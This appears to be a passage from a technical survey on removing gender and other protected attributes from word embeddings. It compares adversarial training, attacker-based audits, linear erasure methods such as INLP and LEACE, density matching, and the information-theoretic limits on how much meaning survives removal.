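What counts as content therefore depends on the use. The source of a text is a nuisance to someone grouping documents by topic, but a historian of political language may want to study the difference between *estate tax* and *death tax*. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a linear method for removing source information from embeddings, tested on congressional bills and newspaper articles. With one embedding model, the share of documents that matched their cluster's main topic rose from 0.35 to 0.51. The researchers warn that the removal can also distort information about topic if topic and source are related.

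*PRISM* (2025) produces a separate political embedding for each news article, which a search engine uses alongside an ordinary content embedding, so politics doesn't have to be removed from the content vectors. More political diversity still means less content similarity, but the search engine can set the balance when it ranks the articles.

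## If the adversary fails, is the attribute gone?

An adversary's failure proves that the attribute is gone only if no other classifier could do better on the finished vectors. That is hard to guarantee, because the adversary learns while the encoder is still changing. The usual check is to fix the encoder and then train another classifier, called an attacker, from scratch. Leakage is how far the attacker performs above chance.

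### Chasing a moving encoder

In the two-number model of gradient reversal, the adversary can fail while the attribute remains easy to recover. Each word has the value a or −a depending on its lean, and during training a and the adversary's weight u keep circling around zero. The adversary classifies every word correctly when a and u have the same sign and every word incorrectly when their signs differ, so on a small circle its accuracy averages close to 50%. But a is almost never zero, so wherever training stops, an attacker needs only a few labelled words to learn which sign means "female" and then classify every word correctly.

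Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, measured such a gap in vectors that represent faces. In one version of their method, the training classifier predicted gender with at most 51.8% accuracy, while a neural network trained afterwards on the same models' output reached at least 62.2%. This may be partly because the training classifier received vectors with random noise added, whereas the stored vectors had none. The attacker does not need a powerful model. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), an ordinary logistic regression recovered a considerable part of the attributes that the adversary had gradually become unable to predict.

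### The tweet experiments

Elazar and Goldberg ran the best-known test, using encodings of whole tweets rather than word vectors. Their encoder was a recurrent network, which reads a tweet's word vectors in order and outputs one vector for the tweet. The main tasks included predicting whether a tweet had originally contained a positive or a negative emoji, and whether it had mentioned another user. The protected attributes were race (inferred from dialect), gender and age, each with two values.

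Each data set had about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing. Both the task labels and the attribute labels were balanced, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The adversary and the attacker had the same architecture, with one hidden layer, and learned from the same tweets.

| Main task and attribute | Encoder trained to predict the attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
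|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy ended at around 50% in every case. For race in the emoji task it was 49.0%, seven points below the attacker's. Adversarial training removed some information, but for gender it reduced the attacker's advantage over guessing by less than a fifth.

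The protected attribute remained detectable even in the tweets the encoder was trained on, so the leak was not just a failure to generalize to new tweets. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on nine tenths of the training tweets and tested them on the rest, where they reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, an attacker predicted race with 59.7% accuracy.

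They also looked for the source of the leak by swapping parts between a protected encoder and an unprotected one. The protected encoder leaked race at 54.8%. Replacing its word vectors with the unprotected encoder's raised the figure to 59.3%, and replacing its recurrent network instead raised it to 67.8%. Most of the leak therefore came from the way the network combined words, which limits what can be concluded about word vectors from the experiment.

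The word vectors did contribute somewhat to the attackers' success, possibly because of rare words. Words in tweets that the attackers consistently classified correctly were significantly rarer than words in tweets on which the attackers were evenly split. Each word in this system had its own vector, so rare words received few corrections. Methods that pass every word through one shared encoder, such as Gaci and colleagues', avoid this problem, though the encoder can still handle unusual words badly.

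### Stronger adversaries

If the adversary is too weak, an obvious remedy is to strengthen it. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, gave the adversary's loss more weight, and trained against several adversaries at once. Here are some of the results, as the distance in points between the attacker's accuracy and 50%:

| Adversary | Race (emoji task) | Gender | Age |
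|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 8,000 hidden units | 7.1 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| Three times the weight | 10.2 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Five adversaries | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Only the set of five adversaries helped with all three attributes, and it still left a leak of four to six points. With five adversaries, accuracy on the main task stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten the network never learned the task. The results were less consistent when the data were unbalanced, with one dialect supplying 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. A single standard adversary reduced the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%, and five reduced it to 58.6%, but two reduced it only to 70.8%.

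Several adversaries add little if they all learn the same thing, and starting them from different random weights does not prevent that. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a loss that makes them differ. Let Hᵢ be a table with one row per tweet and one column per hidden unit of adversary *i*. The extra loss is

λ_diff Σ ‖Hᵢᵀ Hⱼ‖² (all pairs of different adversaries),

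where the squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries. Each entry compares a hidden unit of one adversary with a hidden unit of another. If both units output (1, −1, 1, −1) on four tweets, the entry is 4. If one of them outputs (1, 1, −1, −1) instead, the entry is 0, because the two units respond to different patterns.

Han and colleagues used dialect-labelled tweets with the same kind of imbalance and kept most of the encoder fixed. Adding the extra loss to three adversaries narrowed the gap between the dialects in the sentiment classifier's true positive rate (the share of positive tweets it recognised) from 12.0 points to 8.4, and slightly raised overall accuracy.

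The hidden vectors hardly changed, however. Adversarial training reduced a linear attacker's accuracy at predicting dialect from 70.1% to 61.1% when the attacker used the classifier's output, but only from 85.6% to 84.5% when it used the hidden layer. Han and colleagues attributed this partly to the fixed encoder and concluded that none of the methods they tested gave meaningful privacy. The hidden-layer figure is the relevant one for word embeddings, because people download and reuse the vectors themselves.

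### Does the recovered signal generalise?

A classifier with hundreds of inputs can find patterns that exist only in one collection of data. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested whether the 2018 attackers had done this. They repeated the gender and age experiments, this time with no author's tweets in both the training and test sets. After adversarial training, the attackers' accuracy was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age, still significantly above chance.

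Barrett and colleagues then applied the same attackers to other collections, including blogs, hotel reviews and new samples of tweets. Accuracy for gender was between 48.3% and 52.6%. Accuracy for age was close to 50% except on blogs, where it was 55.1%. The attacker for the unprotected encoder did no better on new collections, predicting age with 67.9% accuracy on the original collection but never above 51.0% on the others. They concluded that the attackers had relied on correlations specific to one sample, and that testing on part of the same sample cannot establish that a representation is biased in general.

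This weakens the 2018 result for gender and age, but it does not show that the encodings contained no information about them. Barrett and colleagues did not retrain the attackers on the new collections. If an attacker trained on tweets fails on blogs, that shows only that the two kinds of text reveal age in different ways, and someone with labelled blogs would train on those instead. They also did not retest race, which had leaked most. Dialect is probably a more general signal than whatever identified gender in the tweets of 436 users.

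With word embeddings, the sample is the list of labelled words. An attacker trained on *waitress* and tested on *waitresses* is much like one trained and tested on different tweets by the same author.

### When a classifier relies on something else

Besides missing information, the adversary may detect the wrong information, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. A classifier trained to predict gender can use anything that correlates with gender, such as profession. Removal guided by that classifier may therefore damage information about profession and leave some information about gender.

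Their example is a vector with two coordinates, one for profession and one for gender. The gender coordinate alone predicts gender perfectly, but they prove that a classifier may still use profession. A max-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If profession also separates the two genders among those examples, giving profession some weight increases that distance.

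Suppose the classifier's direction is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), and two words, (1, 2) and (1, −2), have the same profession value but opposite genders. Subtracting each word's component along the classifier's direction gives (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The profession values, which were equal, now have opposite signs, so a program that used only profession, and was therefore fair, would now treat the two words differently.

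Adversarial training can fail in a related way. The invented data below cover 100 words. An encoder must reduce each word to one number from which a program can determine the sign of p, the profession.

| Number of words | Profession p | Gender g | p + 0.5g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 3 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 24 | −3 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 24 | −3 | −1 | −3.5 |

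If the encoder outputs p alone, the hardest words are at a distance of 1 from the boundary at zero. If it outputs p + 0.5g, they are at 1.5, which gives a lower max-margin loss. A logistic-regression adversary predicts gender correctly for 52 of the 100 words in both cases, and its log loss falls only slightly, from 0.693 to 0.677. But a neural network that can learn separate ranges can classify all 100 words by gender from p + 0.5g, while it would still get only 52 right from p alone.

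How far this applies to word embeddings depends on the proof's assumptions. The proof takes the original vectors as fixed, which fits methods that start from finished embeddings. It also assumes that profession and gender occupy separate coordinates, which should help the classifier and therefore makes its failure more significant. But the adversary and the encoder's transformation are both linear, and a nonlinear adversary would have detected the problem in the example above. The proof that training favors the worse encoder also requires that profession and gender coincide for the hardest words, and that the task gain more than the adversary does. The theorem does not establish how often real data meet these conditions, or how large the effect is.

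Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments without the assumptions, on three real data sets and a synthetic one. They measured reliance on the attribute with a spuriousness score,

|1 − (accuracy of the classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier)|,

with both accuracies taken on the cases that go against the correlation, such as positive tweets in the dialect that mostly supplies negative ones. If a clean classifier gets 90% of those right and the tested one 72%, the score is 0.2. Adversarial training lowered the score on one data set, though not to zero, and did not significantly lower it on the other three. On the synthetic data ordinary training had a score of zero and adversarial training did not. Repeated linear projection did the opposite kind of damage there, and eventually reduced a clean classifier to guessing on its main task.

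A weakness of the score is that the clean classifier is itself an estimate. It learns only from examples with a single value of the attribute, so it has less training data and could differ for reasons other than the attribute.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as removal. Kumar and colleagues require a feature to stay the same when the attribute changes. Independence is a weaker criterion, requiring only that nobody can predict the attribute from the feature. Zhang and colleagues' debiased model, which used the protected variable r to cancel r's effect on another input, achieves independence but fails the stricter test. An attacker can measure only independence, and the spuriousness score is an attempt to measure whether a feature meets the stricter test.

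### At chance until another label is known

Even if a representation is independent of the attribute, so that no attacker can predict the attribute from the representation alone better than chance, someone with one more piece of information may still be able to recover the attribute. For example, suppose there are 200 stereotyped words, half about care work and half about engineering, and a new representation gives each word a single value, + or −.

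| Topic and original lean | Words with + | Words with − |
|---|---|---|
| Care, female | 30 | 30 |
| Care, male | 40 | 0 |
| Engineering, female | 10 | 30 |
| Engineering, male | 0 | 60 |

Forty of the 100 female-leaning words have a +, as do 40 of the 100 male-leaning words. The value is therefore independent of gender, and an attacker who sees only the value is right at most 50% of the time. An attacker who knows only the topic can guess "female" for care and "male" for engineering, and is right 60% of the time. An attacker who knows both can guess "male" for + and "female" for − among care words, and the reverse among engineering words, and is right for 140 of the 200 words, or 70%.

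*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the step from 50% to 60% imputation, because it comes from the topic alone, without the vector. The step from 60% to 70% is conditional leakage, what the vector reveals about gender among words with the same topic.

The conditional leakage in the table is not an accident of the numbers. Suppose there were none, so that the share of words with a + depended only on topic, at s for care and t for engineering. Care words make up 60% of the female-leaning words and 40% of the male-leaning ones, so the shares with a + would be

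0.6s + 0.4t and 0.4s + 0.6t.

The difference is 0.2(s − t), which is zero only if s = t, in which case the value gives no information about topic. He and colleagues prove more generally that if a useful label is associated with the attribute, a representation that is independent of the attribute but informative about the label must leak the attribute within at least one value of the label. They also note that conditional leakage is possible without any association, for example when the value is + if and only if exactly one of two unrelated yes/no labels is true.

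Their experiments used images and linear removal. In one, the useful label for a chest X-ray was whether the patient had a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the image showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. They measured attackers by AUROC, the probability that a random image with a tube gets a higher score than a random image without one, so 0.5 is chance. On the data used to fit the removal, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the method guarantees. On new images, stronger attackers without the diagnosis reached 0.804. This is below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone gives, so an auditor who compared the two would have seen no extra leak. Attackers given the diagnosis, and scored only on comparisons between patients who shared it, reached 0.771.

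Most of that 0.771 comes from nonlinear attackers and from fitting the removal on different images. In a follow-up analysis, He and colleagues fitted the removal on the released images, so the overall linear guarantee held exactly. A linear attacker given the diagnosis then scored 0.564 in one group of patients and 0.530 in the other. This is the most direct evidence for the argument, but the effect is small.

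How much the conditional test matters also depends on how strongly the label and the attribute are associated. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them only weakly associated, scores with and without the label differed by about 0.003 on average. The test should matter more for word embeddings, where gender and topic are strongly associated, as the ranking of occupations from *she* to *he* suggests. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) gives another reason to run it. Tests within each class recovered a misleading attribute about as well from image classifiers treated to remove it as from untreated ones.

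### An audit

For a debiased word embedding, these experiments suggest the following procedure.

1. Fix the vectors that people will actually use, and attack those. If a method hides gender in an internal code and then decodes it, test the decoded vectors as well. In a 2026 study of language-model vectors, *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, adversarial training made gender harder to recover from the vector it targeted, but another vector from the same model still revealed gender almost completely.

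2. Label stereotyped words by their lean in the original embedding and divide them into training and test words. Keep related forms such as *nurse*, *nurses* and *nursing* on the same side, and leave out words that the debiasing method trained on. Then test the attackers on a second list from a different source, to find out whether they learned something general. If accuracy drops, train new attackers on part of that list before concluding that its words are clean.

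3. Train several kinds of attacker from scratch and report the best. Öztürk and colleagues used logistic regression, a deep neural network, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine with a curved boundary. After one linear removal method, logistic regression predicted gender from their face vectors with 48.0% accuracy and the neural network with 96.0%. An adversary that needed four layers to detect party leaning, as in Webson and colleagues' work, is a reason to vary depth too.

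4. Put all inputs on the same scale and give both groups equal weight in training. Öztürk and colleagues found that without these precautions one network assigned every image to the larger group, which looks like successful removal.

5. Establish what chance looks like by repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels. With 200 test words split evenly, guessing alone gives anything from 43% to 57% about 95% of the time, and the best of several attackers will tend towards the top of that range. Run the attackers on the original vectors too, to see how much the method removed.

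6. Repeat the test with topic or part of speech as an extra input. Report the result within each group of words, next to the accuracy that the extra label gives alone. Groups need enough words of both leans, which may rule out the most stereotyped topics.

If an attacker can predict the attribute better than chance on new words, the vectors must contain it. An attacker's failure is much weaker evidence that the attribute is gone, because a better attacker might succeed.

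## Can an attribute be removed without training an adversary?

Instead of training an encoder against an adversary, one can start from finished vectors, find the information a classifier could use to predict the attribute, and delete it. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) favored this approach for word embeddings because adversaries are notoriously hard to train and because adversarial training relies on a main task, which a table of finished word vectors lacks.

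### Deleting one direction at a time

Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), is a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Scale the classifier's weight vector w to length 1, and replace every vector x with x − (w · x) w.
3. Return to step 1 with the new vectors, and stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing.

Step 2 makes w · x zero for every word, so the classifier that supplied w can no longer distinguish gender. A new classifier may still find another direction that predicts gender, so the loop continues. If the attribute has two values, each round removes one dimension.

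Hard debiasing uses the same subtraction but takes its direction from pairs such as *he*/*she*. INLP uses *he* − *she* only to label the words, then learns which directions predict the labels. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled the 7,500 most male-leaning and 7,500 most female-leaning of the 150,000 most common words in GloVe, plus 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier could initially distinguish the male-leaning words from the female-leaning ones with 100% accuracy. Removing ten learned directions reduced its accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions taken from gendered pairs reduced it only to 80.7%. After 35 rounds of INLP, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

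### When one direction is enough

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) replaced the loop with mean projection, a single subtraction that deletes the direction from the average female-leaning vector to the average male-leaning one. The two groups then have the same average, which is exactly the condition for linear guarding.

INLP can need more than one round, as an example with four invented words shows. The female-leaning words are at (1, 0) and (3, 2), and the male-leaning words are at (−1, 0) and (−3, −2). A max-margin classifier, the kind INLP used here, depends on the words nearest the boundary, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so its direction is (1, 0). Deleting the first coordinate leaves second coordinates of 0 and 2 for the female-leaning words and 0 and −2 for the male-leaning words, which still carry information about gender.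 A second round would delete that coordinate too, leaving no dimensions. The group averages differ along (2, 1), and deleting that direction instead puts one word from each group at (0.2, −0.4) and the other at (−0.2, 0.4). This makes the groups identical in a single step and keeps one dimension.

On GloVe, one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach that level. With neutral words as a third class, mean projection needs two directions. Mean projection also disturbed the vocabulary less than INLP. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words and found that mean projection changed 8 of the 120, while INLP changed 43.

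INLP's one apparent advantage was a rise in the score on the word-similarity test SimLex-999, from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of this gain seems to come from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing gender. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, the score rose to 0.478 on average, and 35 random projections alone raised it to 0.447.

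Mean projection is sensitive to outliers because a few extreme words can move an average. Suppose 99 female-leaning words have the value 1, another has −99, and 100 male-leaning words have 0. Both averages are zero, so linear guarding holds under log loss, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 199 of the 200 words correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed a version of mean projection based on a multidimensional median, but it takes too long to compute exactly in 300 dimensions.

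Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced spectral removal in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. The method starts from a matrix of covariances between each coordinate of the vectors and each value of the attribute. It uses a standard decomposition of this matrix to rank directions by how strongly they vary with the attribute, then deletes the top few. On GloVe, deleting one direction did not change a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting the attribute, but deleting two reduced it to 50.2%. The printed formula does not subtract the average vector from the data, so the top direction probably reflected what all the words have in common. The calculation took 0.03 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for INLP.

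### The adversarial game as a search for a projection

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, kept the contest between two players but made both of them linear. A projection P, which deletes k dimensions, takes the place of the encoder, and the adversary is a linear predictor with weights θ. They compete over

min (θ) max (P) of Σ ℓ(z, θ · Px),

where ℓ is the predictor's loss on a word with attribute z. The game needs no task network and no weight λ, because P cannot delete more than k dimensions however much that would hurt the predictor.

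If ℓ is the squared error, the exact solution to the game is to delete the direction of the covariance between the vectors and the attribute. With two groups and centred data, this direction is the difference between the group averages, which mean projection also deletes. Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula for classification losses, so they had to search for a solution. This is difficult because a blend of two projections is usually not a projection. For example, averaging a projection that deletes the first coordinate with one that deletes the second gives a matrix that halves both. Their algorithm, R-LACE, allows these blends during training. It alternates gradient steps for θ and P, and after each round moves P back to the nearest allowed matrix.

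Deleting one dimension was again enough to bring a linear classifier's accuracy on GloVe down to almost 50%, while the classifier was still above chance after INLP had deleted 20. The claim in *Null It Out* that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions can also be true. Gender is predictable along many directions, but a linear classifier's gain in log loss along each one depends on the difference between the group averages. That difference is a single vector, so deleting it removes the gain along every direction.

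The table compares the published GloVe results. Similarity scores are best compared with their own starting values.

| Method | Dimensions deleted | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | at least 35 | 49.3% | 85.0% | 0.373 → 0.489 |
| Mean projection | 1 | 50.6% | 81.6% | 0.373 → 0.385 |
| Spectral removal | 2 | 50.2% | still succeeds | 0.37 → 0.39 |
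| R-LACE | 1 | almost 50% | above 90% | 0.399 → 0.392 |

### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues solved the linear problem exactly in *LEACE* (2023), whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure. They proved that linear guarding holds if and only if every coordinate of the vector has zero covariance with the attribute. For an attribute coded as 0 or 1, with a share p of the words at 1,

Cov(xᵢ, z) = p(1 − p) · (average of xᵢ where z = 1 − average of xᵢ where z = 0),

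so zero covariance and equal averages are the same condition. It follows that mean projection had always guaranteed linear guarding, as had spectral removal with enough directions, although nobody had proved it. What distinguishes these methods is how much else they change.

Let μ be the average vector, Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors, and Σ_xz their covariance with the attribute. The LEACE formula is

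r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − μ).

Here W = Σ^(−1/2) is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, and W⁺ undoes it. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of W Σ_xz. With two groups whose averages differ by δ, and if Σ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ).

Every word moves along δ, as in mean projection, but the distance it moves also depends on its other coordinates. Belrose and colleagues illustrated the benefit with four points. The first coordinate is 1 or −1 and is unrelated to the attribute z, which is also 1 or −1. The second coordinate is the sum of the first coordinate and z.

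| Attribute z | Original | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both methods hide the attribute completely. Mean projection sets the second coordinate to zero, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE uses the first coordinate to restore the harmless part of the second, so the average squared change is only 1.

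LEACE minimizes the average squared distance between old and new vectors among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that achieve linear guarding. This holds for any distance that comes from an inner product, including ordinary distance, so the result does not depend on how one weights the coordinates. But distance between vectors is only a proxy for lost meaning, and individual words can still change a lot when the average change is small. LEACE can also lengthen vectors, and in some layers of language models they grew until the output failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection.

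If every word's attribute is known when the method is applied, shifting each group so that its average embedding equals the overall average changes the embeddings even less. This could suit a fixed vocabulary, but a new word would need a label first.

*LEACE* has no experiment on GloVe. After the method was applied to BERT encodings of biographies, a linear classifier predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. A harsher test was to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of a language model. This raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral removal. Both methods prevent linear classifiers from predicting the attribute, so most of the difference is probably damage to other information.

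The guarantee is exact only for the words used to calculate the formula. He and colleagues showed that, when the original signal is strong, the squared difference between averages that remains on new data scales with the number of dimensions divided by the number of labelled examples. With 300 dimensions, that ratio is 0.02 for 15,000 labelled words and would be 0.67 for the 446 gendered words that Gaci and colleagues used.

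The guarantee also does not rule out the conditional leakage found in the chest X-rays. To limit such leakage in biographies, each round of INLP trained its classifier on a single profession. An adaptation of LEACE by He and colleagues equalises the averages within each of two task groups by removing at most two directions, but the overall averages generally no longer match. On the X-rays, this version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE.

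### Equal averages, different distributions

All the linear methods can leave nonlinear information about gender in the vectors, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose half the female-leaning words are at −1, half are at +1, and every male-leaning word is at 0. Both groups average 0, so the covariance with gender is zero and no linear classifier can improve on the base rate in log loss. LEACE therefore leaves the vectors unchanged. But the absolute value is 1 for every female-leaning word and 0 for every male-leaning one, so it separates the two groups perfectly.

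The table of GloVe results shows that real word vectors also contain nonlinear information. The results also depend on the choice of attacker. After 35 rounds of INLP, a support vector machine with a curved boundary was at chance, while the neural network still reached 85.0%. After R-LACE, the same type of support vector machine exceeded 90%.

One remedy is to add nonlinear features and remove the attribute from those. If x² is added as a feature in the example, its average is 1 in one group and 0 in the other, so a linear method will detect and delete it. Kernel methods do this with very large sets of features without listing them. Shao and colleagues deleted two directions in such a space, and the accuracy of classifiers that used the same features fell to 50.2% or below. But it is hard to know which features an attacker will use. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept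 Erasure*, could stop specific nonlinear classifiers, but the protection did not transfer to different ones. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

### Matching whole distributions

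A density-matching method of July 2025, LEOPARD, tries to make the two groups' whole distributions the same, not just their averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger measure how far apart the distributions are with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares words in pairs. The similarity of two vectors is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is then

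MMD² = (average k within group 1) + (average k within group 2) − 2 × (average k between the groups).

In the one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the average similarity is about 0.57 among female-leaning words, 1 among male-leaning words and 0.61 between the groups. MMD² is therefore about 0.35, even though the two groups have the same mean. With this choice of k, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

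LEOPARD looks for an orthogonal projection that makes MMD² small while keeping r dimensions. It writes the projection as UUᵀ, where U is a matrix with r columns, and minimises

MMD² + γ ‖UᵀU − I‖².

The last term keeps UUᵀ close to a true projection, and the program replaces it with the nearest exact projection at the end. Training minimizes both terms over the same matrix, so no second network has to be trained. MMD left strong linear signals behind, so Saillenfest and Lemberger recommend first deleting the direction found by LEACE and then applying LEOPARD to the remaining dimensions.

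On GloVe, the cascade kept 125 of the 300 dimensions. A neural network's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 51.8%. With neutral words as a third class, its accuracy fell to 36.3%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. The score on the WordSim-353 similarity test fell from 0.70 to 0.64. Two earlier methods that use neural networks without an adversary, FaRM and KRaM, left gender slightly more predictable, at 52.7% and 53.7%, and reduced the similarity score further, to 0.57 and 0.58.

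The projection did less well on other data. On BERT biographies, keeping 150 dimensions left gender predictable with 55.9% accuracy, against a base rate of 53.5%, and lowered the accuracy of predicting profession from 80.0% to 65.5%. On the dialect-labelled tweets, keeping only 15 dimensions still left dialect predictable with 57.2% accuracy and lowered sentiment accuracy by 5.6 points. FaRM and KRaM did better on both measures. Saillenfest and Lemberger blame the projection, which can only delete whole dimensions. In the one-dimensional example, a projection would have to delete the only coordinate, whereas a nonlinear map could keep some of its content. Akbari and colleagues' nonlinear method, Obliviator, traces this kind of trade-off between hiding the attribute and keeping the embeddings useful.

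The GloVe result is the strongest so far for nonlinear removal from word vectors, but it was tested against only one type of attacker. A low MMD on a sample of words also does not guarantee that the distributions match for the rest of the vocabulary.

### What an adversary still offers

Nonlinear removal no longer requires an adversary, since LEOPARD, FaRM and KRaM all do it without one. But an adversary is still more flexible. It learns which patterns reveal the attribute, so nobody has to choose a kernel. It can predict continuous attributes, as the generator in CF-Debias does, whereas LEOPARD needs separate groups. It can also train together with a task network, so that network can reorganise its information instead of losing whole dimensions afterwards.

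As in the tweet experiments, success in adversarial training may be very weak evidence that the attribute is gone. Ravfogel and colleagues compared R-LACE with gradient reversal on BERT, using biographies and profession as the main task. The adversaries ended training close to chance, but new ones predicted gender with over 99% accuracy, whether the training adversary was linear or had a hidden layer. Gradient reversal in this case did not prevent even linear prediction of gender, whereas using R-LACE to delete one dimension from an ordinary fine-tuned BERT reduced gender accuracy to 54.6%. Profession accuracy was about 85% with both methods.

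LEACE is therefore a sensible first step for a finished word embedding. If the vectors will only be used in a linear classifier, that may be enough, though a second classifier trained on the first one's output probabilities can sometimes recover the attribute. If other people will receive the vectors, the nonlinear information matters too. An adversary is one way to remove it, but density matching is easier to train.

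## How much meaning is lost when the attribute is removed?

Linear guarding usually removes little meaning. After LEACE, for example, a classifier's accuracy at predicting profession from biographies fell by only two points. Independence, which protects against every kind of classifier, usually removes more. Some of that loss is unavoidable because content and attribute overlap.

### The information limit

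Let R be a word's new vector, Z its protected attribute and S some content worth keeping, such as the word's topic. If R is independent of Z, then

I(R; S) ≤ H(S) − I(S; Z).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about S minus the part that Z would resolve. The proof takes one line:

Let R be the embedding after removal, S the meaning to be preserved, and Z the protected attribute. If removal is complete, so that I(R; Z) = 0, then I(R; S) ≤ I(R; S, Z) = I(R; Z) + I(R; S | Z) ≤ 0 + H(S | Z) = H(S) − I(S; Z). R therefore lacks at least I(S; Z) of the information in S, which is the amount that the meaning shares with the attribute.

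R cannot carry more information about S than about S and Z together. That joint information is the sum of what R reveals about Z, which is zero, and what R reveals about S once Z is known. The second part can't exceed the uncertainty about S that remains given Z, so neither can R's information about S. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves the same bound for the case where S is the original vector.

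Take 100 words, half about care work and half about engineering. Half lean female and half lean male, and the topic fits the stereotype for 80 of them. Without any other information, the topic has an entropy of 1 bit. For someone who knows the word's lean, the entropy is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits.

So a vector that is independent of gender can keep at most 0.722 bits about the topic, and at least 0.278 bits must go.

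In this example, even the best possible representation falls well short of 0.722 bits. It gives each word one of three values:

| Topic and lean | "Care" | "Engineering" | "Unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care, female | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Care, male | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineering, female | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Engineering, male | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Each value covers equal numbers of female-leaning and male-leaning words, so it carries no information about gender. Together, the values identify the topic of 40 words and give no information about the topic of the other 60, an average of 0.4 bits per word. No design can do better, because a value that always means "care" must cover equal numbers of female-leaning and male-leaning care words, and there are only ten male-leaning care words. The same limit applies to engineering.

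A program that uses these values and guesses on the unclear words gets about 70 of the 100 topics right. No program whose predictions are independent of the attribute can do better. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that the error rates of such a program in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates. Here 80% of the female-leaning words and 20% of the male-leaning ones are about care. A program that predicts "care" for the same share q of both groups is wrong about at least |0.8 − q| of the first and |q − 0.2| of the second, and these add up to at least 0.6. If the groups are the same size, the average error is therefore at least 30%. If they are not, the overall error can be small while the error in the smaller group is large.

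A reader who also knows the attribute can still recover up to 0.722 bits of information about topic. Suppose R records only whether a word fits the stereotype. 80% of the words of either lean fit it, so R is independent of gender. 80% of the words on either topic also fit it, so R alone gives no information about topic. But a reader who has both R and the word's lean can work out the topic exactly. Reserving a dimension for gender allows for this, because the complete vector can still contain content that the other coordinates lose.

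Removing the attribute can preserve all the content only when the two are unrelated. Then I(S; Z) is zero, the base rates are equal, and neither limit requires any loss. If they are related, keeping more content means accepting some leakage. When the proof allows leakage of I(R; Z) instead of zero, the limit on content rises by one bit for every bit of leakage.

He and colleagues' result implies that removing the conditional leakage too would leave no information about topic. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) derives the best trade-off between leakage and predictive signal for partial removal. The further apart the base rates are, the more leakage one has to accept for the same predictive signal.

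### Bits are not meaning

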